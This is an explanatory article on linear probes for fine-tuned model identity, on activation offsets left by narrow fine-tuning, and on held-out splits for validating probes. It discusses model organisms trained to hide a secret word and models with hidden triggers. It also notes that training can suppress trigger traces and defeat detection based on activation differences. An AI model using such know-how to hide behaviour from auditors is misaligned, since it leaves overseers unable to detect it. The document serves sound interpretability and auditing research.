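# Linear probes for model identity in fine-tuned language models, and how to validate them

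## What does it mean to probe a fine-tuned model for its identity?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity contains. Early probes of language models predicted grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech. Others predict facts about the model itself, such as which character it is playing, which documents its developers trained it on, or which of several versions produced the activity. These probes often score close to 100 per cent when developers have trained the model further on a narrow set of texts.

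"Identity" can mean the character a model presents itself as, such as a particular company's customer assistant, or the particular set of weights produced by one training run. A probe may detect either, and its score does not distinguish between them. A feature that only identifies the weights, like a serial number on an engine, may have no effect on how the model behaves.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

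A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied three open models, each with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a standard transformer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, in these models only from earlier ones. The other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector of each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, write this as follows, leaving out a rescaling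 step:

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h(ℓ) is the set of vectors after layer ℓ, and h(0) is the set of vectors that first encode the tokens. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and they call the vector at one layer for one token an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It produces text by picking one of these tokens, appending it and repeating.

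Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a component that enters at an early layer can still be present for a probe to detect many layers later. Attention draws on earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a text can contain information about the whole text.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and personas

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that define each layer's computation) until it predicts the next token well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and it can change every weight. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, and only the two thin matrices B and A change during training. A square matrix 4,096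 wide holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 32 (the inner dimension of B and A) adds about 262,000, or 1.6 per cent. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, the product of one training run.

A persona is the character or named assistant that someone prompts or trains a model to be. After its initial training, a model can continue a text in the voice of many characters. As Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Assistant Axis*, developers then train it to play one of them by default, the helpful AI Assistant. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, can still assign it another. A persona can therefore come from the text the model is processing or from its weights, and an experimenter has to know which.

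Many of the fine-tuned models in this field are model organisms, which researchers train to have a known property so that they can test methods on them. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 of them to test whether the usual way of making them, by adding a round of fine-tuning at the end of training, makes hidden properties unrealistically easy to find.

### Building a probe

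Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of a base model, one on documents about Norvane and the other on documents about Pelluma. Both are fictional ferry operators, and the documents describe each company's routes, staff and customer assistant. A researcher wants to predict which copy produced a given activation. She starts by asking each copy the same 100 questions, which gives her 200 responses.

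Next she chooses a layer, with no rule to settle the choice in advance. Cintas and colleagues found that personas differed clearly only in the final third of the layers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) compared layers 9, 18 and 27 of a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and found that the choice hardly mattered. Many researchers fit a separate probe at every layer and report all the results.

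She also has to choose a token position. The last token of the prompt gives the model's state just before it responds, when both copies have processed the same text. At the first token of the response, the model has begun to settle on an answer. An average over all response tokens reduces the influence of individual words, but it may also reflect differences in what the copies write, for example if the Norvane copy writes longer sentences or mentions boats more often. The research group EleutherAI found that averages gave better probes than the last token on one collection of text-classification datasets and worse probes on another.

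The researcher now has 200 rows of 4,096 numbers, each row with the label "Norvane" or "Pelluma". She standardises the columns, subtracting from each its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, because some coordinates vary over a much wider range than others and the penalty described below would treat them unequally. Then she fits a logistic regression. For a row x this computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

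s = w·x + b

P(Norvane | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The fitting procedure looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the rows and the last term, the L2 penalty, discourages large weights. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe divides that space with a flat boundary at right angles to it.

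With more than two labels, each label k has its own weights and its own sum sₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ, and the probabilities are

P(k | x) = e^(sₖ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

This is the softmax function, and it reduces to the two-label formula when there are only two sums to compare.

With 4,096 adjustable weights, a linear classifier can nearly always separate 200 rows perfectly, even with random labels, so a good fit to these rows would mean almost nothing. The researcher therefore scores the probe on rows she did not use to fit it. In five-fold cross-validation, she divides the rows into five parts, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Deciding which rows count as unseen is harder than it looks, because a test row can share a prompt or a checkpoint with a row used for fitting.

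Bersia and Gaintseva followed this recipe almost exactly. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, training each to use a secret word (book, flag, leaf, moon or wave) in a guessing game and never disclose it. They gave each copy and the base model 100 prompts of a given type, averaged the activations over the response, standardised them and fitted a six-way logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The lowest average accuracy for any combination of layer and prompt type was 98.3 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance.

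### Origins of the method

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to work from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image recognition. They fitted a softmax classifier to the output of each layer and compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure a machine at many points without changing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the error of the probes fell almost steadily from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the deepest layer they probed. Alain and Bengio pointed out that no layer can add information about the image, so the error falls because later layers hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can use.

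Belinkov's formal account of probing starts with one model f. Given an input x, layer l produces an activation f_l(x), from which the probe predicts some property z of x. Work on model identity departs from this scheme, sometimes without this being stated. When the researcher compares her two ferry copies, the inputs are the same and the models differ, so the label describes the model f rather than x. A high score therefore cannot mean what it means in a study of grammar, where the label describes the input.

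### Three designs

"Probing for identity" can mean at least three kinds of experiment, which differ in what the experimenter varies and what the label refers to.

| Design | What stays the same | What varies | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | The weights | The persona in the prompt | The persona that the prompt assigns |
| Several checkpoints | The prompts | The weights | The checkpoint, or the training set behind it |
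| Training-set origin | The weights and the wording of the question | The entity that the question names | The training set in which the entity appeared |

With persona prompts, the researcher needs no fine-tuned model. She tells the base model in the system prompt that it is the assistant of Norvane or of Pelluma. Lu and colleagues collected their data this way. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, combined each prompt with 240 questions, and averaged the activations over the response tokens. They then compared the roles' average vectors directly instead of training a classifier. A successful probe in this design would show that the assigned persona can be detected at the chosen layer and position. But the prompt states the label, so a probe could score perfectly even if the activations only carried forward the word "Norvane".

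The design with several checkpoints leaves the company's name out of the prompt. Both ferry copies receive the same questions, which can be on any topic, and the probe has to tell the copies apart. Success shows that the two sets of weights produce activations that differ in a consistent, linearly separable way. This is a modest finding, because fine-tuning may shift activations by roughly the same amount whatever the input, and the probe could succeed by detecting any such shift. Two copies trained on the same documents in a different order might also be separable, even though they would share a persona. Bersia and Gaintseva note this problem with their own result. Rows from the same checkpoints appeared on both sides of their splits, so the high accuracy may reflect a stable signature of each checkpoint as well as anything connected with the secret word. *Corporate Identity Awareness &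 KPI-Driven Behavior in LLMs* (2026), a small project on Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, used both persona prompts and fine-tuned checkpoints, with invented companies in each, which makes it useful for comparing the two designs.

Training-set origin concerns a single fine-tuned model. Suppose the developer trains one copy on both companies' documents, which mention several thousand invented employees. The researcher asks the model about one employee at a time, always in the same words, and the probe predicts whether the name came from the Norvane or the Pelluma documents. She fits the probe on some of the names and tests it on others. The weights are the same for every question, and if the names themselves give no hint, the text of the question does not contain the answer either. Success would then show that training left a difference between the two groups of names that extends to names the probe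 was not fitted on.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) ran this kind of experiment in *Fresh in Memory*. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another, with every person's name replaced by a random string. A probe distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with more than 90 per cent accuracy when tested on people it had not been fitted to. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, when they mixed all the sets together from the start, used a model without the fine-tuning, or shuffled the labels. The probe picked up something related to when the model had learned about a person. A probe on the ferry employees might pick up the same thing if the developer trained on the Norvane documents first. In this design, "identity" is a property of the training data, so even a perfect score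 would not show whether the model presents itself as either company's assistant.

### Decodable, represented, used

If the probe on the two ferry copies scores 100 per cent, a reader may conclude that the label can be decoded from the activations, that the model represents the persona as such, or that the model uses this representation when it responds. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before.

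A label is decodable if a probe can predict it on new rows better than guessing would. Decodability depends on the kind of probe, the layer, the token position and the set of prompts. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, it may be in a form that only a more flexible classifier could recover. A probe that succeeds on sound test data does show that the label is decodable. Barez and colleagues list this among the proper uses of probes, along with comparing layers and suggesting hypotheses for other methods to test.

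The claim that the model represents the persona means that the direction found by the probe corresponds to being Norvane's assistant, rather than to a writing style or one training run. This claim leads to predictions that the first does not. The same probe should detect the persona in a second copy that the developer trained separately on other Norvane documents, and perhaps also in the base model when a system prompt gives it that persona.

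Bersia and Gaintseva's data show how much the support for the two claims can differ. Besides fitting probes, they took the average difference between the activations of fine-tuned and base models and passed it through the model's own output step to see whether the secret word ranked high. It did when the prompts asked for a hint and the model gave hints freely. On unrelated prompts the word was much harder to recover, and in some settings its rank was close to that obtained with shuffled labels, yet the probe still scored above 98 per cent there. The probe may have found the word in a form that the output step cannot express, or it may equally have found a trace of the checkpoint that has little to do with the word.

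Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a system to represent something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria proposed by Harding, on which a system represents something only if it uses the information to perform its task. On this view, a model cannot represent a persona without using it. The paper objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes the concept less general and so less useful for explanation. Whichever view is right, separating the claim that a model represents a persona from the claim that it uses that information is useful in practice, because different experiments provide evidence about each.

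Harding also requires that a representation can be mistaken. The paper does not adopt this as a criterion, but it helps distinguish a persona from a mark of the training run. If the Norvane copy represents a persona, a misleading prompt should be able to make its activations indicate Pelluma's assistant, and its answers should change to match. A mark of the training run cannot be mistaken in this way, because it comes with the weights whatever character the model is playing.

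The strongest claim is that the model uses the representation, so that its behaviour would differ without it. No probe score can establish this because, as Belinkov explains, researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the probe plays no part in what the model computes. Testing for use requires an intervention such as steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a chosen vector v to the activations while the model is running, replacing h with h + αv, and observe whether the output changes. Lu and colleagues steered the model along the direction that separates the default Assistant from other roles, and found that moving it away from the Assistant end made it more inclined to identify as someone else. This is evidence that the model uses a persona direction, but they obtained that direction from prompts rather than from fine-tuning.

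Researchers can also remove components and look for a change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, after breaking the activations down into many simpler features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour reversed up to 27 per cent of the outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for features chosen at random. Much of what a probe relies on can therefore have little effect on the model's outputs. For the ferry copies, there would be evidence that the model uses the Norvane direction if adding it to the base model made that model respond as Norvane's assistant, or if removing it from the Norvane copy made that copy stop doing so.

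## Why does fine-tuning leave a mark that a linear classifier can read?

A probe may be able to tell the Norvane and Pelluma copies apart because fine-tuning shifted each copy's activations by a different, roughly constant amount, even on texts unrelated to ferries.

### A constant offset and an input-dependent rest

Let h₀(x) be the base model's activation for input x at a fixed layer and token position, and let h_m(x) be the activation of fine-tuned model m at the same place. Then

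h_m(x) = h₀(x) + b_m + r_m(x)

Here b_m, the activation offset, is the average of h_m(x) − h₀(x) over a collection of reference texts, and r_m(x) is the remainder. The equation holds for any model by definition, so it is informative only when r_m(x) is small. The offset depends on the layer, the position and the reference texts. The remainder averages to zero over those texts, but not necessarily over others.

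If both ferry copies read the same passage about Roman roads and r_m(x) is negligible, the Norvane copy produces the activation h₀(x) + b_N and the Pelluma copy produces h₀(x) + b_P. Over many passages, the base model's activations form a cloud of points, and each copy's activations form the same cloud shifted by that copy's offset. A probe with weights w computes w·h, and its average differs between the copies by w·(b_N − b_P), whatever the passages are about. How accurately the probe can tell the copies apart using this difference depends on how much w·h₀(x) varies from passage to passage.

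### How large the offset has to be

Suppose the base activations follow a Gaussian distribution and both copies have the same spread. Along the direction w, the two clouds become two bell curves of equal width. Let D be the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The best boundary lies halfway, at D/2 from each centre, so the best possible accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(D/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

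| Separation D | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 6 | 99.9% |

The direction that gives the largest D is w = Σ⁻¹(b_N − b_P), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the base activations, and this largest value satisfies

D² = (b_N − b_P)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b_N − b_P)

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the base activations vary little. An offset can therefore be tiny compared with the activations and still produce a large D. Under these assumptions, the probability of each copy has exactly the logistic form that the probe uses, so a more complicated classifier could not do better.

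A linear classifier can also combine small shifts across many directions. Activations in Gemma-2-9B have 3,584 coordinates. If these were independent and the two offsets differed by only 0.1 standard deviations in each, D would be 0.1 × √3584, or about 6, and the best accuracy would be 99.9 per cent. One direction alone would give 52 per cent. Real activations are correlated, so the difference may span far fewer independent directions. With 100 of them, D would be 1 and the best accuracy 69 per cent.

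Averaging activations over the tokens of a response also makes the models easier to tell apart, because it reduces the spread of each model's activations without changing their mean. If the variation between tokens were independent, averaging over 400 tokens would cut the standard deviation by a factor of 20, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in a single direction would become a shift of 2 standard deviations. The real gain is smaller because tokens in the same response are correlated.

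A probe's expected accuracy falls below the upper limit of Φ(D/2) because the researcher has to estimate w from a limited number of rows. Suppose that in the example with 3,584 directions she has 80 rows from each copy, scales the directions to equal spread and uses the difference between the two average activations as w. Sampling error in w then lowers the expected accuracy from 99.9 to about 94 per cent, which is still high for two models whose average activations differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in any given direction.

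### Two runs on the same documents

Nothing in this calculation refers to a persona. Suppose the developer trains the Norvane copy twice on the same documents and changes only the random seed, which determines the order of the documents and the starting values of the adapter. Each offset is the sum of a part c that both runs share and a part e specific to the run:

b₁ = c + e₁, b₂ = c + e₂

Comparing the two runs cancels the shared part and leaves e₁ − e₂. If this difference is again 0.1 standard deviations in each of 3,584 independent directions, a probe could distinguish the runs with up to 99.9 per cent accuracy, even though both copies encode the same facts and have the same assistant persona.

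The same problem affects the comparison between companies. The difference between the Norvane and Pelluma offsets is

b_N − b_P = (c_N − c_P) + (e_N − e_P)

where the first bracket comes from the documents and the second from the accidents of each run. With one copy per company, the researcher cannot estimate the two brackets separately, and a perfect score is compatible with a probe that relies entirely on the second.

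### What the offset contains

Other evidence shows that offsets often contain information about the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms built on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that a cake should bake at 450°F. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, which made them misbehave more broadly. Another six played a guessing game with a secret word, and the last had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

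For each organism, Minder and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model and the original on 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they took the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations and averaged it over the texts. This gave five estimates of b_m, one per position.

They first turned each vector into a list of tokens, using two methods. The logit lens, which Bersia and Gaintseva also used, passes the vector through the model's output step. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector while the model processes a prompt that repeats words in a fixed pattern, and records which tokens the model predicts next. For the organism trained to express a love of cats, the Patchscope list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A grading model that was given the training objective rated 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens as relevant, depending on the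 kind of organism and the underlying model. These figures are somewhat inflated, since they come from the best of the five positions. The average activations of either model alone generally gave far fewer relevant tokens.

Next they steered the fine-tuned models by adding a scaled offset at every token while the models answered 20 ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks instead. Across the models, steering made the answers more similar to the training data.

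Finally, they gave the token lists and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to identify the subject of each organism's training. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A comparison agent could send prompts too, but otherwise received only ordinary answers. A grading model scored each description from 1 to 5. For most organisms, a description needed roughly the right topic to score 2 and specific details to score 4.

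| What the agent received | Prompts allowed | Organisms graded 2 or more | Organisms graded 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token lists and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Token lists and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The offsets were more useful for this task than 50 exchanges with the models, even though they were measured on the opening words of unrelated web pages. They revealed the topic much better than the details. The comparison agent did well on the guessing-game organisms, which talk openly about the game.

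The choice of original model made little difference. Minder and colleagues repeated the analysis for five false facts on two models, this time subtracting the activations of the version from before any chat training. The agent's grades hardly changed, even though the differences now also included the effects of chat training. When they compared models before and after ordinary chat training alone, they found little or no readable trace, so the result applies mainly to narrow fine-tuning.

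A probe can score poorly even when the offset is readable. Minder and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation on the same text, which removes h₀(x), and their averaging removed most of r_m(x). A probe receives a single h_m(x) without the original model's activation to subtract, so the variation in h₀(x) remains as noise. Minder and colleagues showed that the offset exists and has meaningful content, but they did not test whether a classifier can detect it from one response.

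### Why uniform training data produces an offset

Minder and colleagues suspect that the offset is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about ferries, a model can lower its training loss (its average prediction error) by making ferry-related words more likely in every context. This doesn't hurt its predictions on ferry documents but should make them worse on other text.

They tested this by removing the offset. With P as the projection onto the direction of b_m, they replaced each activation of the fine-tuned model at the middle layer with

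h̃ = P h₀(x) + (I − P) h_m(x)

so that the component along the offset came from the original model and everything else from the fine-tuned one. They did this for three false facts on each of three small models. On the fine-tuning documents, the loss rose in all three models, which means that the offset had been helping. On ordinary text the loss fell in a Qwen and a Llama model, as the overfitting account predicts. In a Gemma model it rose slightly, but no more than when they replaced the component along an unrelated direction. They attribute this to a more general divergence between the activations of the original and fine-tuned Gemma models.

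Experiments that changed the training procedure support the same conclusion. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. Training on fewer documents also weakened it, although the models then learned the false facts less well. Fine-tuning all the weights left a slightly stronger trace than training a LoRA adapter, so the effect does not depend on LoRA. When Minder and colleagues subtracted the five offset directions from the middle layer throughout training, much of the trace remained, which suggests that a model can learn a similar shift in another way.

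The arithmetic of gradient descent suggests why a shift learned from ferry documents would appear on a passage about Roman roads. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out, training changes a weight matrix by a sum of products, one for each training token t:

ΔW = −η Σₜ gₜ xₜᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, xₜ is the input to the matrix and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. For a new input x, the change adds

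ΔW x = −η Σₜ gₜ (xₜ·x)

Suppose all inputs share a sizeable average component μ, as activations in language models usually do. Then xₜ·x contains the term ‖μ‖² even when the two texts have nothing in common. The added vector therefore contains −η‖μ‖² Σₜ gₜ, which is the same for every x. This sum is large if the documents all push the model's predictions towards ferries, because the gradients gₜ partly align, whereas the gradients from varied documents tend to cancel. This sketch ignores how practical optimisers rescale gradients and how the gradients change during training. Minder and colleagues consider the underlying mechanism unclear.

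### Adapters that act like constant vectors

A LoRA adapter adds BAx to a layer's output. Because BAx depends on the layer's input x, the adapter could in principle add a very different vector for every text. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in practice it may add nearly the same vector for all of them. They were studying why fine-tuned models can answer questions that never appeared in their training. For example, a model that has learned to pick the risky option in invented scenarios can describe itself as risk-seeking. Other tasks required Gemma 3 12B to name a city after learning only its distance and direction from other cities, or to describe a mathematical function after learning only its outputs.

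Wang and colleagues trained an adapter of rank 64 on a single layer. They recorded the vectors that it added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of an enemy fleet. An adapter of this rank can write in up to 64 independent directions. For the tasks they examined, nearly all pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter was writing along essentially one direction on both texts. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.)

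An adapter that writes along one direction doesn't necessarily add a constant vector, because the length and even the sign of what it adds could still depend on the text. Wang and colleagues therefore extracted the direction, fixed its length at the average, and added the resulting vector in place of the adapter. On the function task, the model could also answer the new questions when they added this vector in early layers, though less reliably than with the adapter. They also trained constant vectors from scratch, and these worked as well as the adapters or better on every task without a hidden trigger.

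*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics. Constant vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved performance about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap.

Wang and colleagues trained five vectors for the same function, each with a different random seed, and the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. Runs on the same data can therefore learn the same behaviour through quite different vectors. Adapters may vary less than these directly trained vectors, but the result makes it harder to assume that the run-specific part of the offset is negligible.

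Dang and Ngo (2026), in *One Offset, Many Models*, applied the decomposition to the weights themselves. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by ΔW, and x̄ is the average input to that matrix, then

ΔW x = ΔW x̄ + ΔW(x − x̄)

The first term is constant and the second depends on the input. The study separated the two terms in 31 published models from 26 groups, all fine-tuned to choose a label for a record, such as the right department for a customer's request. Of these models, 22 had gained between 8 and 25 percentage points over their base models on a set of benchmarks. With only the constant term, 20 of the 22 still gained between 4.5 and 10.7 points. With only the input-dependent term, the 22 models kept a median of 94 per cent of their gain.

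A constant offset was enough to produce part of the improvement, but most models did not depend on it because the rest of the fine-tuning had much the same effect. A probe could detect such an offset whether or not the model's behaviour depended on it.

Dang and Ngo also compared the groups' models with one another by measuring how each model's constants shifted the activations at the middle layer. These offsets had average cosine similarities between 0.65 and 0.78, depending on the base model. Training for the same purpose had produced similar offsets, though some of the groups may also have used the same data. The offsets still differed by more than enough for a probe to tell the models apart, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are separated by about 0.77 times that length.

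### Comparing many models by their offsets

If offsets reflect training data, models trained on similar data should have similar offsets. Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, used this to sort fine-tuned models by subject. They represented each model by the vector

v_f = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_f(xᵢ) − h₀(xᵢ)]

which is an offset measured at the last token and the final layer. They used just five prompts, all variants of an instruction with no real content ("Please provide a response"). For each of three base models they trained 15 adapters, three each for law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and coding. The three adapters in a subject learned from separate parts of the same dataset.

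To measure how well the models grouped by subject, they used the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance a to others in its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score of 1 means perfectly tight groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping ones. The offsets scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.09 for the models' written outputs on the same prompts and −0.04 for the adapter weights. After fine-tuning on only 20 examples, 13 of 15 models had offsets closest to the group for the correct subject.

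The offsets were also approximately additive. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and coding together, its offset had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the sum of the offsets from training on each subject separately, compared with 0.70 with the mathematics offset alone and 0.27 with the coding offset alone. The margin over mathematics is small, but the sum was the closest match for every pair of subjects they tried.

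The same results also show differences between runs on the same subject. A silhouette score of 0.61 means that models trained on different parts of one dataset were roughly 39 per cent as far from one another as from the nearest other subject. When the three models in a group had different learning rates, the score fell to 0.38, or 62 per cent. Subject had the larger influence on the offset, but the data sample and training settings also affected it. A probe with one model per subject could use any of these differences. Xu and colleagues did not test models that differed only in their random seed.

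### Where the offset account is incomplete

The input-dependent part r_m(x) is often not small. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 20 guessing-game organisms for each of several base models and found that fine-tuning shifted activations roughly three to five times as much on prompts from the fine-tuning domain as on neutral prompts. A probe fitted on neutral text would therefore learn from a small part of what fine-tuning changed, and a probe fitted on questions about ferries might rely on differences that disappear when the subject changes.

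The calculation with Φ(D/2) also assumed that fine-tuning moves the cloud of activations without changing its shape. If two copies had the same offset and differed only in how widely their activations spread, a linear probe could do little better than guess, but a curved boundary might separate them.

A further complication is that a constant in one layer does not remain constant in the next. If F is the computation performed by the later layers, then for a small offset b

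F(h + b) ≈ F(h) + J(h)b

where J(h), the matrix of derivatives of F, depends on the activation h and so on the text. An offset in an early layer can therefore cause input-dependent changes further on.

Wang and colleagues observed an extreme case of this when they trained Gemma to make risky choices only if the prompt contained a trigger. Adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt was enough to produce this conditional behaviour on new prompts of the same kind. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that the token picks up information from the trigger when there is one. A probe at the layer where they added the vector could detect it on any prompt, even though the behaviour appears only on some.

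The reverse can also happen, with a behaviour that leaves no offset at all on ordinary text. Suppose that

h_m(x) = h₀(x) + g(x)v

where g(x) is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. If a fraction p of the reference texts contain the trigger, the offset is pv. If none of them do, the offset is zero, the model's activations are identical to those of the base model, and no probe of any kind can tell the two apart. Real models with triggers often do leave some trace on ordinary text, but Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that training can suppress it enough to defeat methods that rely on average activation differences.

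Researchers who know the training data can look for such behaviour on the inputs that trigger it. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, including one that replied in French when the prompt contained a particular marker. They subtracted each model's activations on neutral prompts from its activations on up to 500 training prompts, rather than comparing it with the base model. This cancels any constant offset and leaves the input-dependent part. For one model, the activations on neutral prompts already contained signs of the training task, so they took the neutral activations from the base model instead.

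## Which data must be held out for a score to mean anything?

A score on held-out data supports a claim about new cases only in the ways that the held-out data differed from the training data. If the researcher fits her ferry probe on 80 questions and tests it on 20 others, a high score suggests that the probe would work on further questions of the same kind put to the same two copies. The score gives no evidence about a third copy, because the training and test sets both contain rows from the same two copies.

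*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which tests whether activations help predict a model's mistakes, treats each way of splitting the data as measuring a different quantity. One split keeps all responses to a prompt on the same side, so it measures performance on new prompts. Another keeps together all records that share an identifier, and a third holds out whole blocks of identifiers. The same probe can get a different score on each split, and none of these scores is its general accuracy.

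### What each split tests

An activation from checkpoint m on prompt x is still the sum h₀(x) + b_m + r_m(x). The offset b_m has several sources, so it helps to divide it further:

b_m = p + t + e

Here p is the part that any documents about the same persona would produce, t comes from the particular documents the developer used, and e comes from chance details of the run, such as the order of the documents. (In the earlier comparison of two runs on the same documents, p and t together made up the shared part c.) A probe can be said to have found the persona only if it relies on p. The table lists six splits from weakest to strongest.

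| Held out | New in the test rows | Explanation that a high score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Individual responses | The probe memorised single rows |
| Whole prompts | h₀(x) and r_m(x) for those prompts | It relies on each copy's reaction to particular prompts |
| Topics and templates | The same, for a whole kind of prompt | It relies on reactions to one subject or form of words |
| Token positions or elicitation settings | The same, for another position or type of request | It relies on a difference found only in that position or setting |
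| Whole training runs, with new seeds | e | It relies on accidents of particular runs |
| New training texts about the same persona | t and e | It relies on details of one set of documents |

The first four splits leave b_m unchanged, apart from the changes that come with a new position. A probe that relies only on a constant offset can therefore pass all of them, however different the test prompts are from the training prompts. Later splits also don't necessarily include the restrictions of earlier ones, since a researcher can hold out a checkpoint and still reuse the training prompts. The most demanding test uses both a held-out checkpoint and new prompts.

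Holding out prompts is enough to test whether a method recognises known checkpoints, but not to support a claim about personas. *READER* (2026) identifies which of 100 models produced a response, using 500 prompts and one response per model to each. In every fold, it fits on 40,000 responses to 400 prompts and tests on 10,000 responses to the other 100 prompts. All 100 models appear in both the training and test sets, which is appropriate because the method only has to choose among models it has already seen.

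Testing a probe on a new topic does not show whether it works on new checkpoints. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two adapters for each of five base models, one on correct answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and one on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes separated the "honest" from the "dishonest" activations with an AUC of at least 0.9997. (AUC is the probability that a random activation from one class gets a higher score than a random activation from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) On school and college exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the same probes scored above 0.99 for four of the models and 0.91 for the smallest, Pythia-1.4B. The questions were new, but the activations came from the same adapters, so a fixed offset between the adapters would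 have carried over just as well.

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) uses both of the last two splits. It fine-tuned a model on each of 18 datasets with two seeds and computed features from the resulting 36 models. One test fits classifiers on the models from one seed and measures how well they identify the dataset behind each model from the other seed. The datasets belong to five subject domains, and another test measures how well classifiers predict a dataset's domain with both of its models held out of training.

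A classifier can pass the seed test by recognising details of one dataset, because models trained on that dataset appear on both sides of the split. The domain test removes those details. It is probably harsher than the equivalent test for personas, since two datasets from the same domain are likely to differ more than two sets of documents about the same ferry company's assistant. But varying only the seed will not show whether a probe relies on t.

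Some directions stay nearly the same when the fine-tuning data changes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the direction marking how recently a model had learned about a person was roughly parallel across four fine-tuning runs, each with different random names. They suspect that the direction already existed in the original model, which would explain why it was similar across runs.

### Leakage

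Leakage occurs when a probe benefits from information about the test rows that it would not have for new data. The most common cause is repeated sampling. If the researcher draws three responses from each ferry copy to every question, the three have nearly the same h₀(x) and r_m(x). A random split usually puts at least one of them in the training set when another is in the test set, so the probe can score well by matching questions it has already seen. Treating every token of a response as a separate row causes the same problem on a larger scale. Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all rows from one prompt on the same side of the split.

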